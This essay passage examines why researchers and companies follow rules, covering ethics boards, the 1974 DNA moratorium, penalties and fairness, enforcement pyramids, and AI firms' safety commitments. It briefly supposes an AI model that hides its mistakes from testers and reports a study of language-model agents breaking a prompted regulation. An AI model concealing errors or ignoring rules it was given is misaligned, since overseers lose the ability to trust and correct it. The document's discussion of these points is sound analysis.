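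These stories show that some researchers evade review and blame the board's unfairness. They don't show how common this is, or whether the same researchers would have complied with a fairer board. Koocher told Relias Media that the pair sent out more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires and received about 400 to 600 replies, and that some respondents telephoned to tell their stories. People with a grievance had the most reason to call. A researcher who breaks a rule also has a motive to describe the rule-maker as unreasonable.

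Martinson's first survey, *Scientists Behaving Badly* (Martinson, Anderson and de Vries, 2005), found that 0.3 per cent of respondents admitted ignoring major requirements for research on human subjects, and 7.6 per cent admitted circumventing minor ones. Many respondents did not study people, so these requirements did not apply to them. If half of all respondents did study people, about 15 per cent of those subject to the rules would have admitted circumventing minor requirements. Most of the evasion involved these minor requirements, which the researchers may have thought protected nobody.

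The biologists in Gordon and Harton's study gave an average chance of 7 per cent that they would not tell an IRB about a change in a project's sample, one of the lowest averages among the six stories. That average could mean that nearly everyone felt slightly tempted or that a few people would certainly not report the change, and a board would need to respond differently in each case.

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher also asked federally funded investigators what they wanted from an ethics board. Qualities related to fairness ranked highest, and protecting research participants ranked seventh. The investigators may have assumed that any board would protect participants, and may have thought that they would do so themselves, so the ranking doesn't show that they care more about their own treatment than about participants' safety. It shows what would please researchers, which may not be what would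 make them comply.

In another study, Keith-Spiegel gave researchers a story about an investigator who committed misconduct after the board rejected his application. The versions differed in how fairly the board had treated him. According to the grant summary on Grantome, a grants database, Keith-Spiegel expected readers to feel more sympathy for him after unjust treatment and to rate his misconduct as less serious. In the 2006 interview she said that readers who thought he had been treated unfairly were much more sympathetic, but still disagreed with what he did. Because the investigator was fictional, readers could not have been criticising the board to excuse their own past misconduct. But their sympathy for a rule-breaker doesn't show that they would break the rule themselves. Sympathy may have more effect on whether colleagues report him.

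Her advice to boards is easy to follow. She recommends explaining each rejection in writing, letting researchers answer objections in person, and being polite even to rude applicants. One colleague's board announced bad news with a form letter and an X in a box marked "Disapproved". A company's internal safety reviewers could easily avoid that mistake, and writing out their reasons might also reveal when they had none. No university has randomly assigned departments to a more considerate board to test whether such changes reduce evasion, although the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

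### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Scientists have sometimes followed restrictive rules that they largely wrote themselves. In July 1974 eleven prominent researchers, led by the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter called *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. New techniques allowed laboratories to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The signatories feared that someone might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or carried genes from tumour viruses. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments most likely to create such bacteria.

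In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to lift most of the moratorium. Riskier experiments would require stricter containment, and the most dangerous would remain off limits. The NIH issued formal guidelines the following year and made them a condition of its grants.

Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed the moratorium, even though many doubted the danger or disliked how the group had announced it. If that is right, they complied willingly, because no law banned the experiments and nobody had set a penalty. Berg was not a neutral judge of the moratorium's success, and nobody inspected laboratories to check. But a scientist would have gained little from a secret breach, since the reward for a successful experiment comes from publishing it.

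The moratorium fits the theory that people obey rules when they have had a voice in making them, but other explanations fit it too.

- Peer pressure was strong. The signatories included some of the most influential people in the field, and they or their friends would judge other scientists' papers, job applications and grants.
- Most of the work depended on public money. A scientist who defied the moratorium risked annoying the NIH, which the letter had asked to oversee the research.
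- Few laboratories had the materials and skills to do the experiments, so each could see roughly what its rivals were doing.
- Waiting cost little. The full moratorium lasted about seven months, it left most experiments untouched, and competitors were waiting too.

Fear of lawsuits and legislation probably helped as well. Lawyers at Asilomar told the scientists they could be sued if someone was hurt, and many participants expected politicians to write the rules if scientists did not.

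The scientists who disagreed with the restrictions are the best test of legitimacy, because they had no moral reason to comply. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but opposed the restrictions by the time of the conference. If scientists like him complied, it was for some reason other than agreement. They may have thought the group was entitled to decide, but they also had colleagues, grants and reputations to think of, and nobody asked them which mattered most.

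Scientists followed the rules less reliably when they had more to lose by waiting. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had misunderstood the approval process, and they destroyed the material and repeated the work. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an experimental gene therapy on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approval of his university's review board. The NIH withdrew some of his funding. Both cases came after the scientific community's informal request had become official rules, so compliance may appear to have fallen partly because officials were now looking for violations.

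Frontier AI development shares one of the four conditions, since only a few companies can train the most capable models, but it lacks most of the others. The companies rely on private investment rather than public grants, they can profit from work they never publish, and a seven-month delay could cost them far more than it cost a biology laboratory. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company announced such a pause. Most signatories were asking others to stop, whereas Berg's group had mostly asked for restraint from people like themselves.

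### Rules at work

Most frontier AI researchers are employees, so the rules they meet every day come from their company. In *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), Tyler and Steven Blader compared two ways of getting employees to follow rules. One was to monitor employees and reward or punish what they did. The other was to rely on employees' belief that the company's rules were legitimate and that its values matched their own. In surveys of corporate bankers and of a national sample of American employees, these beliefs were more strongly linked to rule-following than rewards and punishments were. Employees who thought their company's procedures were fair were more likely to hold these beliefs.

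The result is hard to apply to safety rules because it combines the two beliefs. An employee who shares the company's values will often agree with its rules but might ignore one that seems pointless, while an employee who accepts the company's authority without sharing its values would follow that rule too. The surveys also relied largely on employees' own accounts of their behaviour, and people who are content at work for other reasons may give favourable answers to every question.

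*Legitimacy and the Exercise of Institutional Authority* (Bain, 2015), a master's thesis, surveyed undergraduates at an American university and controlled for their morality, self-control and perceived risk of punishment. Students who thought the university's authority legitimate were less inclined to cheat in an exam, but no less inclined to plagiarise an essay. The evidence is limited to one questionnaire, completed in class, about what students intended to do. Even so, the difference between the two offences is a reason not to assume that an engineer who respects a company's safety team will follow all of its rules.

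Across many workplaces, employees who see more fairness tend to misbehave less, but the link is modest. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* cites a meta-analysis of counterproductive behaviour at work, such as theft and sabotage. This behaviour had an average correlation of −0.22 with procedural justice and −0.28 with distributive justice. If perceived procedural fairness and misbehaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.22 means that about 43 per cent of employees who see more fairness than the median would still misbehave more than the median, compared with 57 per cent of the others. A company could not predict who would break a rule from employees' opinions of its procedures, although a small average difference could still matter across thousands of decisions.

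Fair procedures may have a stronger effect on whether employees accept a particular decision. The Ethics Resource Center's *Encouraging Employee Reporting Through Procedural Justice*, on which Tyler was an academic adviser, surveyed 612 people who had reported a concern to their company's ethics hotline, after their cases had closed. Their view of the procedure predicted whether they accepted the result (standardised coefficient 0.49) better than their view of how favourable the result was (0.35). Whether investigators had substantiated the complaint had little effect on their view of the procedure.

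The respondents were not much like AI researchers. More than half earned under $20,000 a year, and 38 per cent were 25 or younger. Only 13 per cent of those who had agreed to take part did so, and the Ethics Resource Center thinks that dissatisfied people were more likely to respond. Those who lost might also have called the procedure unfair because they lost, and asking whether the result was favourable only partly removes this problem.

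Accepting a decision can also harm safety. About two-thirds of the respondents were generally unwilling to accept the outcome, but only 39 per cent of this group said they would pursue the matter further inside the company, and 31 per cent would consider going outside it. An AI engineer might report that a model has learned to hide its mistakes from testers, and the company might listen politely but wrongly dismiss the evidence. An engineer who respects the procedure may let the matter drop, while one who thinks it a sham may tell a regulator. Fair treatment would then have strengthened the company's authority but harmed safety.

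### What AI researchers think of regulation

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly measured which policies they support. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues came closer to measuring legitimacy by asking 524 machine-learning researchers how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Respondents had high trust in scientific and international organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. A majority also thought researchers should review work for possible harms before publishing it.

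If trust leads to compliance, researchers might follow a testing rule more willingly when it comes from a scientific body than from a defence ministry. But the survey didn't cover whether researchers would follow either body's rules, and trusting an organisation's motives is only part of believing that it is entitled to decide. The researchers also answered before ChatGPT was released, when few governments had proposed binding rules for general-purpose models.

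Answers in a more recent survey depended heavily on the rule. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI systems that might one day be able to feel. Each person saw a random half of the policy statements. Of the researchers, 41 per cent favoured immediate government regulation of such systems and 40 per cent opposed it, while 66 per cent of the public favoured it. But 78 per cent of the researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them, and 66 per cent opposed a ban.

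So most of these researchers did not object to government authority itself, but they disagreed about when to use it and how far it should go. Dreksler and colleagues asked about a speculative kind of system, though, and opinions about rules for conscious machines may be a poor guide to opinions about testing for biological weapons, for example. The survey also did not cover how respondents behave at work. Researchers who oppose immediate regulation may still follow it carefully once it is law, and some who support it may miss reporting deadlines.

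Professionals may not change their decisions even when their own association has written the rule. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional body in computing, publishes a code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 stories about dilemmas at work. Participants who were told to consider the code did not make detectably different decisions from those in a control group.

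The experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, and the developers may already have known the code's contents. Most programmers also face no real threat of punishment for breaking the code, so the result fits deterrence theory as well as the simpler explanation that general principles give little guidance in particular cases. The result is still evidence against the idea that a respected professional body can change conduct just by publishing its expectations. A rule that specifies which test to run and whom to tell about the result might help an engineer more.

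Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested the compliance theories on AI systems themselves in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. They had twelve language models choose suppliers for a fictional company whose system prompt contained an environmental regulation. The models followed it in 43.5 to 89.5 per cent of trials, and some complied less when the prompt mentioned a small, unlikely fine. These results are not evidence about people, because the models had no money or career at stake and had learned from human writing that includes many stories about fines and obedience. The test of legitimacy varied only how firmly the rule was worded, so it did not show whether fair treatment affects compliance even in language models.

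### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows that an AI company's staff can disagree about whether its internal rules are fair. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

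The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts imply different judgements of the procedure. A company needs rules about confidential information, because an employee who shares model details without permission can create a security risk. If OpenAI heard the three researchers' side, applied a clear rule and would have treated anyone else the same way, the dismissals could have been procedurally fair even if colleagues disliked them. If the rule was vague, or if managers enforced it because the researchers were critical, the dismissals would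 violate consistency and impartiality. Colleagues who cannot see the evidence may side with whoever they already trust, just as drivers judge identical police stops differently depending on their existing opinion of the police.

Nobody has measured how the dismissals affected compliance. They could have made the remaining staff more careful with confidential information, less willing to tell evaluators about problems, or both. A survey showing that employees trusted the company less afterwards would not show how compliance changed, since employees who distrust their managers might follow the safety rules more strictly to protect themselves or the public. Better evidence would be records from before and after October, such as how many concerns staff raised, how many tests they completed on time and how often they departed from the agreed procedure. Other changes at the company in the same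 months would still complicate the comparison.

### Protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish and report certain information, and it also forbids them to retaliate against covered employees who raise some kinds of concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Employees can report these concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

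The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and many engineers who might notice a problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The section also does not name outside evaluators, such as METR, as recipients of protected reports. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected violations of the law to the authorities, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law.

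One way the law could improve compliance is by making violations harder to hide, which makes a penalty more likely and so strengthens deterrence. But even certain detection would not be enough where the fine is much smaller than the gain from breaking the rule, as it was for the imaginary developer that stood to lose $10 million by waiting.

The law also requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The updates address a weakness that the Ethics Resource Center found in ordinary hotlines, whose users often hear only that the company has taken "appropriate action". Regular updates would make the procedure look fairer and might persuade more employees to report problems early, but they could also lead some to wait for an internal investigation when they should contact the state.

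From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymized annual summaries of the reports that employees send to the state. A rise in reports will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies are breaking more rules or that employees feel safer reporting violations. Comparing these reports with those made through companies' internal channels would help, particularly if it showed how often employees went to the state only after their employer had dismissed the concern.

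## Do penalties weaken or support willing compliance?

Penalties can weaken or support willing compliance. A small fine, or one that looks self-serving, can make people less willing to follow a rule. Economists call this crowding out, and rewards and surveillance can cause it too. But a penalty that punishes cheats can keep everyone else willing to comply.

Suppose an AI company reports failed safety tests promptly because its managers think it should. The regulator then introduces a $50,000 fine for late reports. The managers might decide that reporting late is sometimes worth $50,000. They might also be glad that a rival who has never reported on time will now have to pay.

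### Late parents

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly collected their children after closing time. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Their average number of late arrivals rose from 8 a week to about 16 while the fine was in force, and was about 19 after they dropped it. At the other four centres, the average stayed between 8 and 10.

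The usual interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini instead emphasise what parents learned from the fine. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so they may have feared that the centre would do something serious, such as expelling the child, if they were late too often. They could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after the centre removed it.

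If this second explanation is right, the study is not evidence of crowding out. The parents' expected penalty fell, so deterrence theory predicts that they would come late more often. An AI company that had feared an outright ban could react the same way to a law whose worst penalty was a modest fine, such as California's maximum of $1 million.

The result has held up in one repetition. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) used the same design at ten centres and recorded each family's behaviour. Lateness again rose after the fine began, and rose further after it ended. The increase was greatest among families who had often been late before the fine. In online surveys about the same situation, however, people said that a fine would make them come late less often. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would stop lateness, but the fine in their study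 was less than the price of an hour of baby-sitting.

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that runs 32 after-school centres, got the opposite result with a different kind of fine. It spent a year designing the penalty with a working group that included parents and staff, and told parents that lateness disrupted the staff's own family lives. From January 2013 it charged between €1 and €10 per quarter-hour, depending on family income, and warned that it could exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) estimate that late arrivals fell by about 40 per cent, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

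The 2012 figure is an extrapolation from the 11 centres that had kept full records. Those centres recorded a similar fall, from 271 late arrivals in the first five months of 2012 to 157 in the same months of 2013, although lateness rose at three of them. There was no control group, so some other change in 2013 may have caused the fall. The town also combined several measures: it consulted parents, explained the fine, made it larger and threatened exclusion. Its success is consistent with the theory that fair procedure makes penalties more acceptable, but a large penalty could have produced the same result without consultation.

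### Who benefits from the penalty?

A laboratory game gives better evidence that fairness matters. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) anonymously paired 238 students at the University of Bonn. One student in each pair, the investor, could send up to ten units of money to the other, the trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent. The investor also asked for a certain amount back, but the trustee could return any amount or nothing. In some pairs, the investor could announce in advance that the trustee would be fined four units for returning less than requested.

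Trustees returned 41 per cent of the tripled money when no fine was available, 30 per cent when the investor threatened one, and 48 per cent when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. When the investor asked for more than an equal split of the final earnings, the threat was associated with a fall in the returned share from 60 to 22 per cent. When the investor asked for an equal split or less, the fall was from 43 to 35 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

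The comparison is imperfect because investors chose whether to threaten a fine. Those who made no threat also sent more money, which encouraged trustees to be generous. After Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the amount sent, the threat still reduced the amount returned by about 4.6 units. But only 15 investors in the first experiment waived the fine, so the figures for fair and greedy requests come from very few people. The fine was also small, since a trustee who received 30 units and returned nothing lost only four.

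Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that the moral legitimacy of a penalty is crucial. They contrast their game with experiments in which group members contribute to a common fund and punishing those who contribute nothing increases cooperation. Rules against releasing dangerous models are more like the common-fund experiments, provided developers believe the rules protect the public. A start-up that thinks a rule mainly protects its largest competitor may react to a fine as the trustees reacted to greedy investors.

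People may choose penalties even when they know these are counterproductive. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, investors who threatened a fine earned 9.2 units on average, while those who waived it earned 13.8. Fehr and Rockenbach then showed 50 new investors how trustees had behaved, and 34 still threatened a fine, apparently because they wanted cheats to suffer. A legislature might favour heavy fines for the same reason, whatever their effect on compliance.

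Penalties can also provoke people into breaking more rules. According to criminologist Lawrence Sherman's defiance theory, this happens when offenders have weak ties to the authority or the community it represents, think the penalty is unfair and condemns them rather than what they did, and refuse to admit that they feel ashamed. The Australian investor who began paying tradesmen in cash to deprive the government of tax fits much of this description. *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (Sherman, 1993) applies the theory to groups as well as individuals. If officials publicly called an AI company reckless over a paperwork error, its managers might stop volunteering information and move some research abroad.

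Sherman adds that a penalty can make the community more law-abiding while making the punished offender less so. A regulator could therefore wrongly conclude that a fine had failed if it measured only the fined company's behaviour, or miss that company's defiance if it measured only the rest of the industry.

### Contingent consent

Penalties may support willing compliance because few people want to be the only one obeying a burdensome rule. The political scientist Margaret Levi studied why citizens pay taxes and accept military service when they could often avoid both. In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*, she argues that their consent depends on whether they think the government is fair and other citizens are doing their share. A taxpayer who believes the tax office is honest may still stop paying if the neighbours evade tax and go unpunished.

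Punishing people who evade tax can therefore protect other taxpayers' willingness to pay. Levi (1996), in *A State of Trust*, argues that governments sometimes create trust between citizens by using coercion properly, because people can take risks with strangers when someone else will monitor and punish cheats. If a regulator reliably inspects every AI company, each company can assume that its rivals are running the required tests without investigating them itself. The regulator has to do what it announces, since Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, defines a trustworthy government partly as one that keeps its promises. News of other companies' penalties reassured American environmental managers who already meant to comply, which seems consistent with Levi's argument.

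A company may comply only when its rivals do for either of two reasons. Its managers may accept the rule but think it unfair to comply alone, which is Levi's idea. Or they may be indifferent to the rule but unwilling to lose customers to a competitor that releases its model sooner. Inspecting the competitor addresses both concerns, so the company's response would not show which one it had.

Crowding out and contingent consent are compatible, because the parents and trustees faced a penalty themselves, while Levi's argument is about how penalties affect everyone else. But a law usually threatens willing and unwilling companies alike, so a regulator needs a way to punish cheats without antagonising the companies that would have complied anyway.

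### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known proposal for doing this is responsive regulation, which means enforcement that starts with persuasion and moves to penalties if persuasion fails. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set it out in 1992 and drew it as a pyramid, with the mild measures that regulators should use most often at the wide base and the harshest at the tip. An AI regulator that found gaps in a company's test report might proceed as follows:

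1. An official discusses the gaps with the company, and they agree on a date for a better report.
2. If the company misses the date, the regulator sends a formal warning.
3. If the company ignores the warning, the regulator fines it $5 million.
4. If the company still does not comply, the regulator suspends sales of the model.
5. As a last resort, the regulator bars the company from releasing new models.

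If the company corrects the report at any stage, the regulator moves back down.

*Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (Braithwaite, 2018) gives several reasons to try persuasion before penalties. People see coercion as more legitimate when the authority has tried talking first. An inspector might tell a manager that there will be no penalty this time, but that a repeat of the problem will mean referring the company to prosecutors. If the manager agrees that this is reasonable, a later prosecution will probably seem fair. Starting with persuasion also avoids crowding out the motives of people who already want to comply. Braithwaite cites a study of intentions to commit corporate crime in which threats mattered, but personal moral codes mattered more.

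The other main reason is that regulators have limited resources. Suppose 100 companies break a rule and the regulator can prosecute only ten. If it picks ten at random, each company has a 10 per cent chance of prosecution. If it first warns all 100, and no more than ten ignore the warning, it can prosecute every company that does. If 50 ignore it, each of them has only a 20 per cent chance of prosecution, and the strategy fails. Braithwaite therefore insists that companies must believe the regulator will keep escalating until the problem is fixed. This should be easier with a handful of frontier developers than with thousands of small firms, as long as the law allows penalties large enough to deter the developers.

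Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion and escalates to penalties, which gives companies a chance to learn from a first offence. But the first release of a dangerous AI model might cause irreversible harm, particularly if anyone can download it. Braithwaite allows regulators to skip the lower levels in exceptional cases, such as when a violent offender vows to kill someone. An AI regulator could suspend a risky release immediately but use persuasion for late paperwork.

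The pyramid also conflicts with consistency, one of the elements of procedural justice. Two companies that break the same rule may receive different penalties because one apologised and the other hired lawyers. Braithwaite accepts this and rejects the principle of equal punishment for equal wrongs. But a rival that sees only the lighter penalty may suspect favouritism, which would weaken the assurance that keeps companies willing to comply. Publishing the pyramid's steps and the reasons for each decision would reduce this problem.

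#### Does the pyramid work?

Nielsen and Parker (2009) point out in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers have rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole. Braithwaite explains that a sequence of measures is hard to test because a company that complies after a fine may be responding to the fine, the earlier warning or both. He reports that a pyramid for multinational companies that illegally shifted profits abroad raised an extra billion dollars in tax for every million spent on it. This return does not show whether persuasion contributed anything, and Braithwaite concedes that observing when companies start to pay gives only low-quality information about which step worked.

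Parker and Nielsen studied how Australian businesses saw their competition regulator, the ACCC. Businesses that saw it as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair also had better attitudes to compliance. This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether companies respond to penalties and fairness together, but as with the police and tax surveys, the causation could run the other way. Managing compliance can also be symbolic, since a company can appoint a compliance officer and still fix prices. Only a minority of the businesses saw the ACCC as responsive, so a regulator that uses an enforcement pyramid might not get the benefit.

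*Why meta-research matters to regulation and governance scholarship* (Jeroen van der Heijden, 2021) synthesised the empirical research on responsive regulation. An earlier summary of the findings, *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), warns that front-line officials who lack guidance or training in using their extra discretion may enforce the law inconsistently or play favourites. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) notes that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out, and suggests that they like the pyramid partly because it justifies their professional autonomy. Its popularity is therefore poor evidence that it works.

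Braithwaite lists a 2016 review of corporate-crime deterrence among publications showing that responsive regulation is effective, but in a 2018 essay he calls the evidence on enforcement against corporate crime limited. The case for applying the enforcement pyramid to AI depends more on its reasoning than on evidence that it works.

### How much crowding out would make a larger fine backfire?

An invented example can show when a larger fine would reduce compliance. An AI developer must decide whether to run some required safety tests. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and the developer complies if

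pF + r + m ≥ 1 + 4(1 − q)

The left side contains the developer's reasons to comply. The expected fine is pF, as in the deterrence inequality, r is the loss of reputation the developer expects from breaking the rule, and m is the weight it gives to following a legitimate authority, measured as the amount it would give up to do so. The right side is the cost of complying. The tests cost 1, and the developer also loses sales to rivals that skip them. The share of rivals that comply is q, so the lost sales range from 0 if all of them comply to 4 if none do.

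Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest share of complying rivals at which the developer will comply too:

q = (5 − pF − r − m) / 4

| Situation | pF | r | m | Lowest q | Rivals needed, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator has no legitimacy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| The developer accepts its authority | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| The fine doubles and acceptance is unchanged | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 3 |
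| The fine doubles and acceptance falls | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4 |

If the regulator has no legitimacy, the developer complies only if every rival does. With some legitimacy, it complies even if some rivals cheat, and a larger fine means it complies even if more of them do. But if the developer thinks the larger fine is unfair and m, the weight it gives the regulator, falls from 1 to 0.3, it needs more rivals to comply than before the increase. Doubling the fine offsets a fall in m of up to 0.5, so it backfires if m falls further. A larger fine always helps if the developer gave the regulator no weight to begin with, because there is no willing compliance to lose.

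The last column matters because frontier developers have few serious rivals. A developer with four rivals will comply only if at least three of them do, and doubling the fine doesn't change that number if acceptance stays the same. If acceptance falls, the developer will comply only if all four do, so one rival breaking the rules is enough to make it stop.

Suppose all five companies are like the developer in the second row. None then has a reason to change its behavior if all five comply, or if all five skip the tests. The same fine and the same degree of legitimacy can therefore produce full compliance or none, depending on what each company expects the others to do. A regulator could move them from one outcome to the other by publishing credible inspection results, without raising the fine.

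The example also shows why legitimacy is so hard to measure from behaviour. A company with r = 0.5 and m = 1 respects the regulator, while a company with r = 1.5 and m = 0 cares only about its reputation. Both have r + m = 1.5, so they make the same choice for every fine and every number of complying rivals, and no compliance record, however long, could distinguish them.

To separate the two motives, researchers would need a situation that changes only one of them. If an offence were certain to stay out of the news, r would fall to zero for both companies. With an expected fine of 0.5, company A would still comply if at least 87.5 per cent of its rivals did, while company B would not comply even if all of them did. Such situations are rare, and company A might still worry about a leak. A company that complied because it agreed with the rule, a motive the inequality leaves out, would also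 appear to have a high m.

The amounts are arbitrary, and Tyler might object to giving m a monetary value, since people who feel obliged to obey may not weigh that obligation against money. But if no amount of money can outweigh m, a company that feels the obligation should comply however much it costs, and the weak correlations in Tyler's surveys suggest that few people behave this way.

### Safety commitments with penalties

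*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a more elaborate model, in which developers can choose whether to accept the threat of a penalty. Two developers race to build an AI system that earns a large prize. In each round, a developer can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or ignore them and move faster. Ignoring them creates a risk of disaster, and a developer that suffers one loses everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most, as in models of biological evolution, rather than reason about what is best.

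In the main examples, ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If they avoid disaster, two unsafe developers earn about 1.5 times as much per round as two safe ones, so they do better on average when the risk of disaster is below one in three. Above that level, both would be better off being safe. But an unsafe developer competing against a safe one wins the whole prize, so the unsafe strategy still spreads when the risk is below about 78 per cent. Han and colleagues think rules are needed between these two figures, where competition pushes developers towards a choice that leaves them all worse off.

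One study compared punishing every unsafe developer with punishing only those that break a promise. Before the race, each developer can offer to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If a developer then breaks its promise, either its rival slows it down, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution does. A developer that refuses to promise faces no penalty.

When punishment was effective and came at little loss to the punisher, punishing every unsafe developer suppressed risk-taking even where the risk was low and worth taking. When punishment was less efficient, much of the unsafe behaviour at medium risk persisted. Safety commitments did better in both cases. Where the risk was low, developers refused to promise and raced ahead. Across much of the medium range, the most successful developers promised to be safe, kept the promise if the other side had also made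 it, and punished anyone who broke it. They ignored safety when the other side refused to promise, so refusing brought no advantage.

This strategy resembles contingent consent because developers act safely only if others do. But it does not involve legitimacy, since no developer in the model believes that anyone is entitled to decide or feels bound by a promise. In the terms of the worked example, m is always zero. The model shows that commitments with penalties could work among developers that care only about winning, but it cannot show whether fairness would add anything.

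The most serious limitation of Han and colleagues' model is that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. The model therefore treats a 30 per cent chance of disaster as worth taking, since two unsafe developers would still earn about 5 per cent more on average than two safe ones (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). If a disaster could also kill members of the public, a much smaller risk would justify stopping both developers, and letting them refuse to promise would be a dangerous loophole.

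The model also assumes that a rival or an institution can see whether a developer acted safely in the previous round. Real companies can hide what happened in an internal test, and they have no lawful way to slow a rival down, although a regulator could suspend the rival's releases. The model covers only two developers at a time, but Han and colleagues expect similar results with more. They also found that developers who promised safety and ignored it could survive when punishment was inefficient. Developers in the model are penalized for breaking promises, but most of the voluntary commitments AI companies have made carry no such penalty, so the model is not evidence that companies will keep them.

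## Have AI companies kept the safety promises they made freely?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary safety promises, broken others and rewritten several. Most of these promises carry no specific penalty, so they test whether a company will follow a rule just because it has accepted it. But a company may keep its promise for reasons other than legitimacy, such as profit from the promised conduct or the hope that good behaviour now will bring a milder law later.

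It also matters who asked for the promise. The White House requested one set in 2023, and governments at a summit in Seoul obtained another in 2024. Companies then wrote their own safety frameworks, which are published plans for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that laboratories' commitments are voluntary because the laboratories designed them that way. A company may keep its word by following its own framework and still think that no regulator has the right to tell it what to do.

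### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. These included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased models from theft, rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, and publishing what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they made them knowing that regulation might follow.

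Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

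OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 52 per cent in their preprint and 54 per cent in the published abstract; the individual scores average about 52.5 per cent. The average for securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no published evidence, so the low score for security probably reflects a lack of disclosure more than a lack of security. Companies have a strong commercial reason to guard a model's weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that describing security measures in full could help thieves, and that only one of the eight commitments required companies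 to publish anything.

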